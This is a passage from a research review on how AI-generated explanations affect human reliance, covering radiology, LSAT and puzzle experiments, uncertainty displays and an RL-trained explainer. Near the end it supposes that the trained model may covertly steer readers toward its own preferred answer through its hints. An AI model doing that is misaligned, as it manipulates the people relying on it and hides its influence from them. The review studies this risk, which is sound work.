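Experts might be less easily misled, because they can compare an explanation with their own knowledge. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Fool Me Once?* with 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays with the help of an AI's suggestions, such as "pneumonia", which were right 70% of the time. They saw the suggestion alone for 20 X-rays, with a heatmap for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for 20. The written explanations came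 from a model trained on sentences from real radiology reports.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the four formats. But when the AI's suggestion was wrong, people were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. People also liked text best, and thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although both were right equally often.

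Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, whether or not the AI's suggestion was right. For example, an explanation can correctly describe a shadow on the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. When the suggestion was wrong but the explanation was mostly correct, people were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than without an explanation. Checking explanations for accuracy does not remove this danger, because the accurate details help make the wrong suggestion believable.

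*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result from a later experiment with specialists. In the experiment, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, were not significantly more accurate than those without AI.

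The 7.2-point advantage may come partly from better diagnoses, because GPT-4 was right on 80% of the cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it didn't. A radiologist who follows the advice gains 5 points from one extra correct case out of 20. The advantage remained significant in a statistical model that adjusted for this difference. But when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases on which all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong, they found no significant benefit from the step-by-step format. That test left out the cases where the advice differed most, so it could have missed a real effect.

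Spitzer and colleagues believe that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors notice mistakes. The figures for wrong diagnoses give only partial support:

| Advice | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% |
| List of five diagnoses | 63.3% to 80.0% |

The ranges are for cases in which the explanation was correct or incorrect. Radiologists were much better at rejecting incorrect diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning than with the list, but no better than with the diagnosis alone. They also followed correct diagnoses about as often when the reasoning was wrong (94.0%) as when it was right (90.8%), which suggests they weren't checking the reasoning closely.

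Other clinical studies measure whether doctors follow advice, but not whether following it was the right decision. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour* (2025) reports that clinicians accepted advice more often when it came with a written clinical explanation than when it came alone or with SHAP results. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a list of important features did not significantly increase the influence of the AI's suggestion, and several doctors said the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. Rewriting such a list as a convincing paragraph might have increased acceptance, but that would improve decisions only if the suggestions were good.

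### Text that readers can check

The largest benefit from text was on logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people ten multiple-choice questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5. They kept the AI's accuracy at 60%. Twenty people saw only the AI's answer, and three other groups of 20 also saw something else:

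| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations raised accuracy by 24 points. About 16 of these points came from people accepting more of the AI's right answers, and 8 came from people correcting more of its wrong ones. Correcting an answer meant choosing the right one instead, which is harder than just rejecting the AI's. The people who saw these explanations were also the only group that did better than the AI, so they can't just have been agreeing with it more often.

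Text helped here but not in the experiment with student and income predictions, probably in part because a logic question contains everything needed to answer it. A reader can check each step of an argument against the question, whereas a table of personal details doesn't prove whether a student will pass. Even with the best kind of help, people still failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

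The size of the benefit is uncertain because each group had only 20 people. The article reports the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for the correction of wrong answers, so one of the two is probably a copying error.

In another of the team's experiments, people who read written explanations rarely corrected the AI's wrong answers, even though they could check them. The task was to find the missing shape in a grid, and each puzzle contained all the information needed to solve it. People averaged 24.6% alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with the AI's answer, whether or not they also saw text, a heatmap or probabilities. Those who read text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 84.2% of right answers but corrected only 16.2% of wrong ones. The text may have described the shapes badly, or people may have found it hard to match the words to the picture.

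Another 27 people solved similar puzzles in three stages, so the team could separate the explanation's effect from the answer's. Accuracy was 37.0% without help, 49.8% after people saw the AI's answer, and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation, which was either text or a heatmap. Confidence hardly changed after the answer, then rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation. Because confidence rose when accuracy did not, designers should be cautious about ratings like those in the study by Truss and colleagues, where text increased both perceived understanding and trust.

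### Remedies for over-reliance

Showing people the AI's uncertainty has had mixed results. On the visual puzzles, people who saw the probability of each option corrected 37.5% of wrong answers, more than any other group, although the differences among groups were not quite significant (p = .055). On the logic questions, people who saw probabilities did no better than those who saw only the answer. Marusich and colleagues cite their own earlier experiment, in which adding information about uncertainty to a prediction improved decisions.

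Cohen and colleagues also used the probabilities to decide when to involve a person. Their rule uses the AI's answer if its most likely option is far enough ahead of the second, and the person's answer otherwise. It would have got 69.5% of the puzzles right, compared with 60% for the AI and 60.5% for the people who saw the probabilities. However, the team calculated the 69.5% afterward from those people's answers, and nobody has worked under the rule.

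Adding a heatmap to the text may also help. In the X-ray study, it removed the drop in accuracy that text caused when the suggestion was wrong. The combination worked best when the accuracy of the explanation matched that of the suggestion, with an advantage of 6.3 points over no explanation. It seemed to do harm when they didn't match, and a doctor can't know in advance whether they do. The dog-breed experiment is another reason for doubt, because people accepted more wrong predictions with heatmaps and text than with heatmaps alone.

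Explingo's developers suggested hiding narratives that an automatic grader scores too low. No experiment described here has tested that, but He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, tested something close to it by showing people the grades. Their participants had to decide whether an AI's answer about a photograph was right without seeing the photograph, as a blind user might. They read the AI's explanation and, in one version of the test, a quality score that multiplied two measures:

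- Visual fidelity is the share of details in the explanation that GPT-4o confirms when it looks at the photograph.
- Contrastiveness is how strongly the explanation supports the AI's answer, divided by its total support for all the possible answers.

In one example, the AI wrongly answered that a photograph showed noon, and its explanation mentioned shadows and a clock. GPT-4o confirmed half of the details, so visual fidelity was 0.50. The explanation's support was 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon and almost nothing for the other options, so contrastiveness was 0.98 / 1.72, or about 0.57. The combined score of 0.50 × 0.57 ≈ 0.29 is a clear warning. Showing people such scores raised their accuracy by 11.1 points and reduced how often they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points.

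These scores work because they are related to whether the answer is right. A grade for how well a narrative matches its SHAP values doesn't measure whether the prediction is right. It can catch a narrative that reports the wrong direction for a feature, but an accurate narrative about a wrong prediction would get full marks and still be shown. The doctors who read mostly correct text about wrong suggestions were in this situation.

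Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to write explanations that lead to good decisions. People had to judge whether a short passage was written by a person or an AI. The explanations listed features to look for but gave no verdict. People given ordinary explanations from leading language models were right in 51.3% of 21,263 decisions, barely better than guessing.

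The team used these decisions to train a small network that predicts how people will respond to a given passage and explanation. They then trained Qwen 3.6, an open model, to write new explanations. If $q$ is the predicted chance that a reader will decide correctly, the reward for an explanation is

$$r=\max\{1+\log q,\;-5\}$$

An explanation scores about 0.89 if it is expected to lead 90% of readers to the right answer, 0.31 if 50%, and −1.30 if 10%, so the formula heavily penalizes misleading text. In a randomized test, the trained model's explanations raised people's accuracy to 63.7%, at least 8 points higher than explanations from other training methods, which included rewarding the model for text that an LLM judge preferred and for getting the answer right itself.

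This is direct evidence that, at least on this task, training a model to write text that improves people's decisions works better than training it to write high-quality text. However, the model may have learned to choose hints that point toward whichever answer it considers right. Readers would then be following the model's opinion without knowing it, and would be wrong whenever the model was. An average accuracy of 63.7% can't show whether that happened.

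Lukassen and colleagues propose showing readers a separate warning before the narrative when an input is unusual. Ordinary software could produce the warning by comparing each feature with its range in the training data. In the electricity example, the software would report that the household's recent use was lower than in any week in that data, even if the narrative sounded reasonable. The team has not tested this with people or LLM judges.
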